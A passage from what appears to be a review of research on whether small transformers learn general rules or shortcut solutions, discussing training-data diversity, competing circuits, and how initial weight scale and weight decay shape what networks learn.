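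This shows that the orbit network contained more physics than its fine-tuned behaviour suggested, but not that it used that physics to predict orbits. Probes can also succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six networks with random weights passed a threshold that the researchers had previously used to show that a network had learned a physical quantity. Even if Internò and colleagues are right that the pretrained network has the useful feature, fine-tuning on a small dataset will fail to pick it up, and the user will still get the poor predictions that Vafa and colleagues found.

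Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in how the network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Token embeddings start out random, so the network had to learn which positions are close together, and it learned this only partly. The best linear prediction of the coordinates from the learned embeddings had an R² of 0.86, which preserves the rough layout of an orbit but scrambles nearby positions. Without accurate distances, the network would struggle to calculate a force that depends on them.

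In a simpler task with waves, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of training tokens *D* and the number of intervals *V*:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 *D*<sup>−1.15</sup> *V*<sup>1.33</sup>

A network therefore needs a little more than twice as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of intervals doubles. Larger embeddings helped only up to about eight dimensions.

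The team then avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers and adding random noise during training to keep small errors from building up. This network predicted orbits better than the versions with tokens, but it still did not tend towards Newton's approach. When it was given 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, which are all that Newton's laws require, probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (0.9).

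The network with the longer context also predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured fitting an ellipse over calculating forces. Liu and colleagues expect a network that calculates forces to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this by fine-tuning either network on a new task.

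## How varied the training data must be for a transformer to learn the rule

In tasks simpler than predicting orbits, researchers can sometimes prove which training data lead to which rule. They train small transformers from scratch on sequences generated by a short program, so they know the intended rule and at least one shortcut that also fits the data. They can also set how often the two give different answers. But the tasks are artificial, and a network with a few layers may not learn the way a large one does.

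### Copying the token after a trigger

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied sequences of random tokens in which a special token, the trigger, appears twice. The network has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is always the same as the token after the first. In the training sequences, the number of random tokens before the first trigger always equaled the number between the copied token and the second trigger. If both numbers are 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the token to copy is at position 5, and the second trigger is at position 9.

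Two rules fit such data perfectly. One is the induction head, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The other is the positional shortcut, which uses only position. When the second trigger is at position *T*, it copies the token at position (*T* + 1)/2, which is position 5 in the example. The rules give different results only when the gaps differ. With gaps of 1 and 5, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the token to copy is at position 3, so the shortcut copies a random token from position 5.

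Which rule the network learns depends on how varied the gaps are. Kawata and colleagues measured this with the max-sum ratio. If a gap of length ℓ has probability *q*<sub>ℓ</sub>, the ratio is

*R* = max(*q*<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ) / Σ(*q*<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ)

A low ratio means varied gaps. When all the gaps are equally likely, the probabilities cancel, so for gaps of 1 to 4

*R* = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.48

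and for gaps of 10 to 13

*R* = (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/13) = 0.28

Both sets contain four gap lengths, but the set with longer gaps has a lower ratio, close to the minimum of 0.25 for four lengths. A single gap length gives a ratio of 1.

The formula comes from the first steps of training. The network at first attends equally to all *T* tokens, so the training signal from any one token is proportional to 1/*T*, or roughly 1/ℓ. For each gap length, training stores a separate link between two positions, with a strength of about *q*<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ. All the sequences strengthen the same induction head, so their contributions add up to Σ(*q*<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ). But the network has to learn to detect each of the *N* possible trigger tokens, which divides this sum by *N*. The induction head is therefore stronger than the strongest positional link when *R* is below about 1/*N*.

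For unlimited training data, the main theorem makes this precise with two thresholds, both of order 1/*N*. The trained network predicts the right token in every test sequence up to its maximum length, even with unequal gaps, if *R* is below the lower threshold, and fails on some test sequences if *R* is above the upper one. The theorem does not give the constants, so it can't be used to determine whether 0.28 is low enough for, say, three triggers. Under a further theorem, the same transition very probably occurs with a finite training set, provided the set is large enough. The required number of examples grows as a power of the vocabulary size and also increases with the number of different gap lengths.

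Using longer gaps can lower the ratio with much less computation than widening their range. Suppose there are ten triggers and *R* must be at most 1/10. If all gaps in the range are equally likely, a range starting at 1 must extend to 12,367, while one starting at 10 need only extend to 26. Because longer sequences take more computation, Kawata and colleagues looked for the distribution that requires the least computation on average. It uses only gaps from 1 to *N*, with probabilities proportional to their length.

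The proofs rely on large simplifications. The transformer has one layer, and each of its two weight matrices is trained with a single large gradient step. The input at each position also includes the identity of the previous token, so the theorem assumes part of the induction head that a normal transformer would need an earlier layer to learn. Kawata and colleagues therefore also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way, with one trigger. Accuracy on unequal gaps again improved as the range of training gaps widened, though the transition was less sharp. With a narrow range, the network more often output the token that the positional shortcut would have copied.

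Variety helps in this task because every gap length is an example of the same rule. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a similar result for another simplified transformer, where training on diverse tasks speeds up learning only when the tasks share some structure.

### Counting instead of following the state

Training data can also vary too little in a quantity that matters only to the method the network uses. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule. A simple example is a switch that flips on every 1 and stays as it is on every 0, so its state shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (their parity). Applying the rule one symbol at a time takes as many successive steps as there are symbols, but a transformer has only as many as it has layers.

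Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. It can combine the effects of each pair of neighbouring symbols, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 symbols. For a large class, the solvable automata, the number of layers need not grow with the length at all. The paper calls all these solutions shortcuts because they save steps. They can be right on every input, so they need not be shortcuts in the sense of rules that fail to transfer.

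In practice, the networks often learned a shortcut. The team trained shallow transformers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs scored over 99% on new sequences of the same kind. On parity, the networks seem to have counted the 1s and then looked up whether the count was odd. The automaton never uses this count, but a network that does must learn the answer for each count separately. Odd and even counts were both common in training, but only about one random sequence in 25,000 contains 70 or more 1s. Accuracy fell when the count was rare, when the proportion of 1s changed, and when sequences were longer than those in training.

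A recurrent network, which updates its state after every symbol, kept perfect accuracy in these tests. So did a transformer trained to write out each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent tokens. Changing the method of computation, rather than using more varied sequences, therefore fixed the problem here.

### Arithmetic with fixed and shuffled premises

In another experiment, more varied data made a network do worse. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on chains of addition and subtraction, such as

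*a* = 6 + 2, *b* = *a* − 3, *c* = 4 + *b*, *c* = ?

Numbers wrapped around to 0 after 22. The training problems had one to five steps, and the network had to answer without writing down intermediate values.

At first, the premises (the equations) always appeared in the order of the calculation. With this ordering, the network solved all new problems of up to five steps. It also got 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems right, although it had never seen problems that long.

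Activation patching indicates that the model calculated step by step. The team changed a number in the problem and copied the resulting activations into a run on the original problem, one small block of layers and positions at a time. The blocks that affected the output were at the end of each equation, in deeper layers for later equations. In a second test, the team changed the numbers in the first two equations but kept the result of the second equation the same. The copied activations then had little effect from the point where the model had computed that result, but they continued to have an effect when the result changed. Later steps therefore used the intermediate result rather than the numbers used to compute it.

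The team then trained the network on the same kind of problems with shuffled premises. It solved about 40% of five-step problems, whatever the order of the premises in the test. Most of its errors came from equations that subtract a variable, such as *b* = 3 − *a*. The table shows the network's percentage accuracy on problems with the premises in order.

| Steps | No variables subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
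|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Guessing among 23 possible answers would score about 4%. Lin, Xie and colleagues concluded that the network was chaining numbers, which means adding and subtracting them as they appear without working out the variables. In the example above, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is correct in any order. But if the second equation is *b* = 3 − *a*, the 6 and the 2 should be subtracted, so chaining gives the wrong answer.

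Patching supports this explanation. When no equation subtracted a variable, only the activations at the numbers and at the output affected the answer. When an equation did subtract a variable, the activations at that variable also affected it. However, the team ran this test on a larger model initialized with GPT-2's pretrained weights, because the networks trained from scratch were too inaccurate.

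These results show that removing a shortcut by varying the training data helps only if the network can learn the intended rule instead. When the equations came in a fixed order, each one used the result of the one before, so the network never had to read the variables' names. Lin, Xie and colleagues call even this solution a shortcut pattern. Shuffling the equations made it useless, just as varied gaps weaken the positional shortcut in the copying task. But the copying network could easily learn the induction head instead, whereas the arithmetic network had to find the equation that defines each variable and then calculate in the right order, all in one pass through its layers. It learned chaining, which is easier but only sometimes gives the right answer.

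Chaining also differs from the positional shortcut in that it fails on the training data, so an ordinary in-distribution test is enough to reveal the failure. After the first equation, a quarter of the equations subtract a variable, so chaining is reliable on only 56% of three-step problems and 32% of five-step problems.

The team found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when it had to answer without writing out any steps. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. This is consistent with chaining, but such problems may simply be harder to solve without written steps, even for a method that tracks the variables properly.

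### Too few examples or too little variety

A network can fail on some inputs because it has seen too few examples like them, or because its training data lack a kind of variation. More data of the same kind can fix only the first problem. Kawata and colleagues' main theorem already assumes unlimited data, so adding sequences with the same gaps would not help a network that has learned the positional shortcut.

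The failure on shuffled arithmetic was partly due to too few examples. Only 0.4% of five-step problems subtract a variable in all four later equations, so a set of 25,000 five-step templates contains about 100 of them. The larger model, which started from pretrained weights, got 5% of these problems right with the premises in order. Its score rose to 25% when the team doubled the number of templates, and to 47% with 500,000 five-step templates. Adding more orderings of the same templates did not reliably help. Lin, Xie and colleagues concluded that more data does not fix the underlying flaw, but the score was still rising at the largest size they tried.

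Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found a clear case of training data with too little variety. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on invented facts and on two-hop questions, which combine two facts, like the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics. The model learned to answer questions with new combinations of facts. But when the team never used certain facts as the second hop in training, the model consistently failed on new questions that did, even though the training data included those facts as first hops and, in one version, as separate statements.

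Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts only. The models learned that *a* leads to *b* and that *b* leads to *c*, but could not get from *a* to *c*. In this data, *b* is an output in one fact and an input in the other, and nothing requires the network to represent both the same way. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) had suggested a similar cause. Activation patching supports this explanation. When Lin, Chen and Xu replaced the activations for the input *b* with those the model produced for the answer *b*, the model could not go on to *c*.

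Their remedy, the identity bridge, adds training examples in which both the input and the answer are *b*. These examples contain no new facts, but they raised accuracy on the unseen two-hop questions to nearly 100% in the simplest version of the task. When the team kept only some of the identity examples, accuracy closely matched the fraction kept. They also proved that a one-layer model that gives every token equal attention succeeds with the identity examples and fails without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves in another simplified setting that the examples are necessary.

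However, the models may not have learned to reason in two steps. The simplified model learned a direct association from *a* to *c* that bypasses *b*, and GPT-2's outputs had a similar structure. This association is enough when each starting point has only one possible answer. If a starting point has *C* possible answers, depending on the first relation, the association doesn't determine which is correct, and choosing among them at random would be right 1/*C* of the time. Accuracy fell as the team raised *C* from 1 to 9, in GPT-2 and in three newer designs, though smaller starting weights or a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the decline. The first version of *Identity Bridge* presented the method as enabling implicit reasoning, while the revised version calls the learned solution a shortcut.

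Training examples may constrain the answer to one missing case more than another, even when a network learns the examples equally well. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) withheld one pair of operations at a time from training. Accuracy on the remaining pairs was always between 88% and 94%. In four cases the paper examines closely, accuracy on the withheld pair ranged from 28% to 73%, and it was highest where the other examples most constrained the missing answers.

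More varied training data can also lower the score on familiar problems. In *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), transformers trained to write programs from the most diverse data solved about 19% of problems on every kind of test. Those trained on a narrower set solved 30.5% of problems of the kind they had trained on and about 10% of others.

### Competition between circuits

A circuit is a group of weights that together carry out one computation. Several circuits may lower the loss on the same data, and training can favour one over another. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two-layer transformers that have to complete pairs, such as answering *h* after the sequence "*a b*, *g h*, *g*". An induction head can find the answer by looking up what followed the earlier *g*. If *h* nearly always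 follows *g* in the training data, a network can also memorise that association and ignore the rest of the sequence.

Memorising works unless the token is a rare one that the network has never met before, or a common one that has an unusual partner in this sequence. Call the share of rare tokens *f*<sub>r</sub>, and the share of common tokens with an unusual partner *f*<sub>v</sub>. In the experiments, the memorised associations formed first. Musat and colleagues proved that these associations then reduce the gradient that builds the induction head to a fraction

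*f*<sub>r</sub> + (1 − *f*<sub>r</sub>)*f*<sub>v</sub>

of what it would otherwise be. If both shares are 10%, the induction head gets 19% of the gradient and forms later. If both are zero, it gets almost none. This is gradient starvation again, and it shows which kind of variety matters: a large vocabulary does not help the induction head if every token always has the same partner. Repetition within a sequence does help. If the relevant pair occurs several times in a long sequence, the gradient grows in proportion to the number of occurrences. The proofs assume an idealised transformer with fixed embeddings at right angles to one another.

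Having fewer counterexamples does not always make the rule harder to learn. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. A network counted as having learned the rule if, at some point in training, it correctly classified all 2,048 counterexamples in a test set, even if it later lost the ability. When cue and label agreed in 50% of training examples, which made the cue useless, none of 30 two-layer networks with two attention heads per layer learned the rule. When they agreed in 90%, 23 of the 30 did. The opposite happened with one-layer, single-head networks, where the number that learned the rule fell from 10 to none.

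Chou and Hoang suggest that once the cue has made the other examples easy, the counterexamples supply most of the gradient, as in the logistic regression with two features, and that a larger network can use this gradient to learn the rule. But this explanation does not fit their results on a related task with three possible answers. The two-layer networks learned the rule in 93% of runs when the cue was right 15% of the time, in 90% when it was right half the time, and in none when it was right a third of the time, which is chance. A cue that is right at most half the time cannot make most examples easy. Perhaps any correlation between the cue and the answer, positive or negative, helps the network begin to learn a task in which no single number is otherwise much use for predicting the answer.

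Which circuit a transformer learns can also depend on its random starting weights. In a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, an induction head can use any two of the layers, so there are three possible circuits. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and mapped which circuit formed, finding some very sharp boundaries. A large starting weight in one circuit could also help another by suppressing the third, so a circuit whose own weights started large did not necessarily form. All three circuits copy the right token, so which one forms does not determine whether the network learns the rule.

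Transformers trained on the same data can differ in whether they learn to sort lists longer than those they trained on. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, using the same data in the same order but different starting weights. All the networks they compared sorted lists of that length perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks lost no accuracy, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. The networks that needed both layers could also sort much longer lists almost perfectly, but those that needed only one could not.

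The cause seems to be numbers that lie close together, which are rare in short lists but common in long ones. The networks that relied on one attention layer failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers, so they already had this weakness at the training length, but random tests almost never exposed it. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, however, networks that relied on one attention layer transferred better, so the simpler solution is not always the one that transfers. In the sorting task, Gatmiry and colleagues could steer training towards either solution by changing the size of each layer's starting weights.

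## The size of the initial weights and embeddings

Gatmiry and colleagues could steer a small transformer towards either of two sorting methods by changing the size of each layer's starting weights. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University make a broader claim, that transformers tend to learn rules when all their starting weights are small and tend to memorise when the weights are large. They describe this initialisation scale with a number γ. Software draws each starting weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation

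*d*<sup>−γ</sup>

where *d* is the number of inputs to the layer. A larger γ therefore means smaller weights. Many standard methods correspond to γ = 0.5. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.022 at γ = 0.5 and 0.0005 at γ = 1, which is 45 times smaller.

### Four operations and one false answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on short sequences of numbers. Token 1 means add 5, token 2 means add 1, token 3 means subtract 2 and token 4 means subtract 8. Every sequence contains two of these tokens side by side, and the network has to apply both operations to the number just before them and ignore the other numbers. If the sequence contains "23, 1, 2", the answer is 23 + 5 + 1 = 29.

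Four operations make 16 ordered pairs. In training, 14 pairs had the correct answer. The pair (3,4) should subtract 10, but the team gave it a false answer that subtracts 6. They held out (4,3) as the test. Given 50 followed by (4,3), a network that has learned the separate operations should answer 40, and a network that copies the mirrored pair (3,4) should answer 44.

The training data do not determine which answer is right. All four operations add or subtract, so their order makes no difference, and five of the six mirrored pairs appear in training in both orders with the same answer. A network that ignores order fits all the training data and answers 44, while a network that answers 40 has to treat (3,4) as an exception.

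| Starting weights | What the network learns | Answer to "50, 4, 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Small | four operations | 40 |
| Larger | ten pairs, ignoring order | 44 |
| Larger still | each training example separately | unreliable |

The team plotted these outcomes in a phase diagram of γ against the number of layers. Small initial weights led to the four operations, and larger ones led to the mirrored answer. Deep networks that started with very large weights did badly even on new sequences containing pairs they had trained on, as one would expect from a pure lookup solution. GPT-2, which has several attention heads per layer, showed a similar trend over a narrower range of γ.

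The diagram shows which solutions a setting can reach rather than which one it usually reaches. For each setting, Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates and kept the highest score for each of the two answers, so the two scores could come from different runs. They then averaged over three random seeds. Raising the learning rate made a three-layer network with γ = 0.5 more likely to learn the separate operations, as did stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step.

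In their explanation, a network with tiny weights has to enlarge them before it can fit anything, and it stops once it fits the training data. The simplest solution that nearly fits has four mappings, one for each operation. The next simplest has ten, one for each of the four doubled pairs, such as (1,1), and one for each of the six mirrored pairs. A network with large weights can already produce complicated outputs, so it can fit every example with small adjustments.

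Differences inside two-layer networks fit this account. With γ = 0.5, the first layer brought the two operation tokens together at the end of the sequence, where mirrored pairs had almost the same activations. The second layer then brought in the number. With γ = 0.8, the first layer brought the number to each operation token separately, and the second layer combined the results. This network also had similar activations for different problems with the same answer. For example, 36 followed by (3,3) and 30 followed by (2,2) both give 32, and their activations pointed in nearly the same direction in this network but not in the γ = 0.5 network, which had larger initial weights.

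The team also reports better transfer on three public datasets of artificial language and reasoning problems. On one of them, COGS, both kinds of network scored over 99% in distribution when they had enough training data, but those with small initial weights did clearly better on new combinations. However, these networks also had stronger weight decay in these tests, which can favour the rule on its own, so the comparison does not show how much the initial weights contributed.

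### What an embedding learns first

The difficulty of growing weights explains why a network might prefer few mappings, but not how gradient descent finds them. To explain this, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) studied the token embeddings in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*. They trained a two-layer transformer on a rule task and a lookup task at the same time. In the rule task, the model had to add two tokens from 11 to 20 to the number before them. In the lookup task, the two tokens were from 1 to 10, and each combination of a number and two tokens had its own random answer.

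With large starting weights (γ = 0.3), the network learned both tasks at nearly the same speed and did not improve on pairs of rule tokens left out of training. With small starting weights (γ = 0.8), it learned the rule much faster than the lookup task and also improved on those pairs.

To explain this, they analysed a simpler network that adds up the embeddings of its input tokens and passes the sum through one hidden layer. When the starting weights are very small, the embedding *w*<sub>s</sub> of a token *s* at first changes at the rate

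d*w*<sub>s</sub>/d*t* = *r*<sub>s</sub> (*P*<sub>s</sub> − 1/*V*) *W*<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> *W*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>

The factors are as follows:

- *r*<sub>s</sub> is the share of all tokens in the training data that are *s*, so common tokens move faster.
- *P*<sub>s</sub> is a list with one entry for each possible label, giving how often that label is the right answer when *s* is in the input.
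- 1/*V*, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary, is the probability that the untrained network gives to each label. Its outputs are all close to zero, so it treats every label as equally likely.
- *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are the weights between the embeddings and the output. Multiplying by them (T means transposed) turns an error in the labels into a direction in the space of embeddings.

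The other tokens in the input do not appear in the equation because a hidden layer is almost linear when its inputs are very small. Since the two weight matrices are the same for every token, two embeddings can move in different directions only if their tokens occur with different labels.

This is why the network starts learning the rule first. When token 11 is in the input, the answers range from 43 to 151, and when token 20 is, they range from 52 to 160. Each rule token shifts the answers by a different amount, so the rule tokens' embeddings soon separate, and tokens with similar values stay closer together. The lookup tokens all occur with the same spread of random answers, so gradient descent pushes their embeddings the same way, and the network cannot memorise their answers until it can tell the tokens apart. Yao and colleagues derived a similar equation for a one-layer transformer,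 where attention with very small weights averages over the tokens.

They also trained GPT-2 on a mixture of generated logic problems (PrOntoQA) and simple children's stories (TinyStories). It learned the logic problems faster. Early in training, the embeddings of tokens from the logic problems were less alike than those from the stories, with an average cosine similarity of 0.123 rather than 0.531 (1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction). This fits the theory, but generated logic problems are probably also more repetitive than stories, which would make them easier to learn at any scale.

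### From single tokens to their context

The equation describes only the beginning of training. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) extends it to later stages. The paper sorts the statistics that can shape a token's embedding by how much context they involve. The simplest is the distribution of labels that occur with the token, which is *P*<sub>s</sub> again. The next is the joint distribution of the label and one other token in the input, then of the label and two other tokens, and so on.

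For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that all of these statistics contribute to the gradient, but not equally. Every additional context token multiplies the contribution by another embedding, and the embeddings start out small. Compared with the simplest statistic, the contribution of one that involves *m* context tokens therefore starts out smaller by a factor of order

*d*<sup>−*m*γ</sup>

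With embeddings of 128 numbers and γ = 0.8, each context token adds a handicap of a factor of nearly 50, ignoring constants. This handicap disappears as training enlarges the embeddings. The name "Context Staircase" refers to the resulting order, in which the model first learns statistics that use no context, then statistics that use progressively more.

An addition task with the numbers 1 to 40 shows two of the steps. The embeddings first lined up in numerical order, as the distributions of sums predict, because larger numbers occur with larger sums. Much later, the embeddings of odd and even numbers also separated. This pattern appears only in statistics that involve the second number.

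In other tasks, the first step doesn't help. The researchers trained networks to add two numbers from 1 to 20 and give the remainder after dividing by *M*. When *M* was 4, 5, 10 or 20, the networks needed thousands of passes through the data to reach 95% accuracy, but for other values they typically needed a few hundred. Training took longer for these four values because they divide 20. For example, the numbers 1 to 20 include five with each remainder after division by 4, so whatever the first number is, all four answers are equally common. Every token then has the same *P*<sub>s</sub>, and the embeddings all move the same way at first. If *M* is 7, three numbers have each remainder from 1 to 6 but only two are multiples of 7, so the labels are slightly uneven.

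A small imbalance can thus be enough to get learning started. This may be why Chou and Hoang's networks usually learned their three-answer task, but never learned it when the cue's accuracy was exactly at chance.

A network can develop orderly embeddings without learning the rule. In the remainder task, an attention-only network developed embeddings with a clear mathematical structure but still failed, because its later computations could not use them.

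The researchers also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens and examined the embeddings of 200 common tokens. Early in training, tokens had similar embeddings if similar tokens tended to follow them. This correspondence peaked quickly, then weakened without disappearing. Statistics that included an earlier token accounted well for the embeddings through the rest of training. This order matches the theory, but showing that small starting weights cause it would require comparing the run with an otherwise identical one whose weights started at the standard scale.

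### Small weights can favour a rule or a cue

These papers say that small initial weights favour rules because they keep the network simple. But the statistics that the network learns first are the same ones that make a word a cue. According to the equation, an embedding moves whenever its token's labels are unevenly distributed, whatever the reason. In SNLI, the embedding of "nobody" should therefore move towards "contradiction" at once when the starting weights are small, well before the network can compare the hypothesis with the premise.

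The two descriptions are consistent because a preference for simplicity favours whichever available solution is simplest. In the experiment with four operations, that was the rule, since the alternatives were a table of ten pairs and a table of every example. In a dataset with a strong cue, the cue is usually simpler than the rule. This preference is the simplicity bias of the earlier theory, and small weights would make it stronger at the start of training.

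In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task, each of the two numbers that determine the label occurs equally often with both labels. *P*<sub>s</sub> is therefore ½ for each label, the same as the untrained network's prediction, so the numbers' embeddings would not move. A cue that is right 95% of the time has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, so its embedding would move immediately. Their network had no token embeddings, but it also learned the cue first, for much the same reason.

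An experiment in the 2025 paper by Yao and colleagues supports this reading. It compared two lookup tasks with random answers, so neither had a rule to find. In one, the answers came from the same range for every input. In the other, the range depended on the tokens in the input, and the network learned this task much faster. The early advantage therefore comes from tokens having distinctive labels, rather than from rules as such.

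Small weights should thus favor a rule when its tokens have distinctive labels and the only alternative is a table without a pattern. They should favor a cue when it has more distinctive labels than the core feature. When no token has distinctive labels, as in the remainder task, small weights should slow learning.

A network may later stop relying on a cue that it learned first. According to the Context Staircase, statistics involving more context gain influence as the embeddings grow, and counterexamples to the cue would then supply most of the error signal. None of these experiments planted a misleading cue, so they don't show whether a network with small initial weights gives up such a cue sooner or later than one with standard weights.

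### Small weights in language-model pretraining

Hang, Yao and colleagues ran the largest test of small starting weights, reported in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026). They pretrained four language models, with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 36 billion tokens of web pages, Wikipedia, code and mathematics. They trained each size with the standard γ of 0.5 and with γ = 1, which makes the starting weights smaller. The smaller weights lowered the loss on new text at every size, but the improvement shrank from about 0.05 for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest.

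The team traced this to two features of the usual transformer design. The first is normalisation. Before each block of computation, the model rescales its activations by dividing them by

√(*m* + ε)

where *m* is their mean square and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With 2,048 activations, *m* starts at about 5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for γ = 0.5 and 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for γ = 1. A common value of ε is 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is negligible in the first case but about 40 times as large as *m* in the second. The constant then determines the result, and the rescaling no longer works as intended. Reducing ε to 10<sup>−12</sup> lowered the largest model's loss by about 0.038 with γ = 1 and by 0.001 with γ = 0.5.

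The second feature is the attention sink, the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Small starting weights strengthened this tendency. Hang and colleagues added a gate to each attention head, which lets the model turn down the head's output. The gate lowered the loss by a further 0.047 with γ = 1, compared with 0.004 with γ = 0.5.

With both changes, small weights kept their advantage as the models grew. The team estimates that this advantage was worth about as much as making the model 79% larger. Results were similar for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, tested up to a total of about 3 billion parameters.

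Making the weights even smaller did not help. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that begins with the token's embedding. At the start of training, the sum of the layers' outputs is about *d*<sup>1−γ</sup> times as large as the embedding, so the two are about equal in size at γ = 1. When γ is greater than 1, the layers contribute almost nothing at first, and the measured loss rose again.

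The next table gives the largest model's benchmark scores in per cent. Both columns include the two design changes, so they differ only in the starting weights.

| Benchmark | What it tests | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 27.28 | 29.01 |
| TriviaQA | recall of facts | 8.80 | 13.00 |
| MMLU | academic subjects | 25.32 | 27.11 |
| HellaSwag | continuing a description | 38.74 | 43.38 |
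| BBH | mixed reasoning | 28.18 | 29.50 |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 40.17 | 40.22 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 2.70 | 7.60 |
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 6.00 | 10.00 |
| Average | | 22.15 | 24.98 |

Every score rose, but all of them are low. (Hang and colleagues give the first average as 22.47, but their eight scores average 22.15.) MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the gain on MATH500 is 20 more problems out of 500. The gains also extend beyond reasoning, since TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, gained slightly more than MATH500. The results suggest that small weights make a model of this size better in general, which is useful but different from making it prefer rules to memorisation.

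They also don't measure reliance on shortcuts. HellaSwag had one of the largest gains, but LLaMA-2 did well on it without seeing the question, so a better score might even come from better use of cues in the options. To test for reliance on shortcuts, researchers could fine-tune both versions of the model on MultiNLI and compare them on HANS, using enough runs to account for the large variation between runs.

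An analysis of 4 billion tokens of new text gives some indirect evidence. Most tokens became no easier to predict with small initial weights, and some became slightly harder. The gains were largest for fairly difficult tokens, not the most difficult ones. In a worked mathematics problem, for example, the model improved on the tokens that follow from earlier steps. Hang and colleagues conclude that small initial weights help the model use context. That would favour many core features, but a shortcut cue can also depend on context, as word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis does.

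### Whether the choice becomes fixed

Zhi-Qin John Xu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of all four papers above, so tests by other researchers are especially valuable. Zhang and colleagues cite a related 2022 finding by Liu and colleagues that the size of the starting weights influences grokking, where a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), Ali, of Columbia University, ran a more direct test and asked when during training a network settles on a rule or a lookup solution.

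The task resembles the one with four operations. There are 16 numbers and eight operation tokens, and each operation is a random reshuffling of the numbers. For example, one might turn 3 into 11 and 11 into 6. The network is given a number and two operations, which it has to apply in order. Training used 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations, and the test used the other 19. Order matters here, so copying the answer from the mirrored pair does not work.

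Ali trained two-layer transformers for 20,000 steps and switched weight decay on for only part of that time. Every run with weight decay had the same total amount, calculated as the decay strength multiplied by the number of steps it was on.

| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on new pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74 |
| All, at a quarter of the strength | 91 |

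Decay in the second quarter of training worked as well as decay throughout, and decay in the first quarter made no difference. Ali concludes that whether the network learns the rule depends on a sharply limited period of training. The paper's introduction lists the last 5,000 steps among the periods when decay has no effect, but the measured accuracy for that period was 74%.

That figure is evidence that the choice of solution is not fixed, even after three quarters of the training. After 15,000 steps without decay, the network should have been on its way to the lookup solution, since the networks that never had decay ended with only 15% accuracy on new pairs. Another 5,000 steps with decay brought it most of the way to the rule. In four-layer networks, accuracy was 43% with late decay, nearly as high as with decay in the middle of training (46% to 54%), and 11% with no decay.

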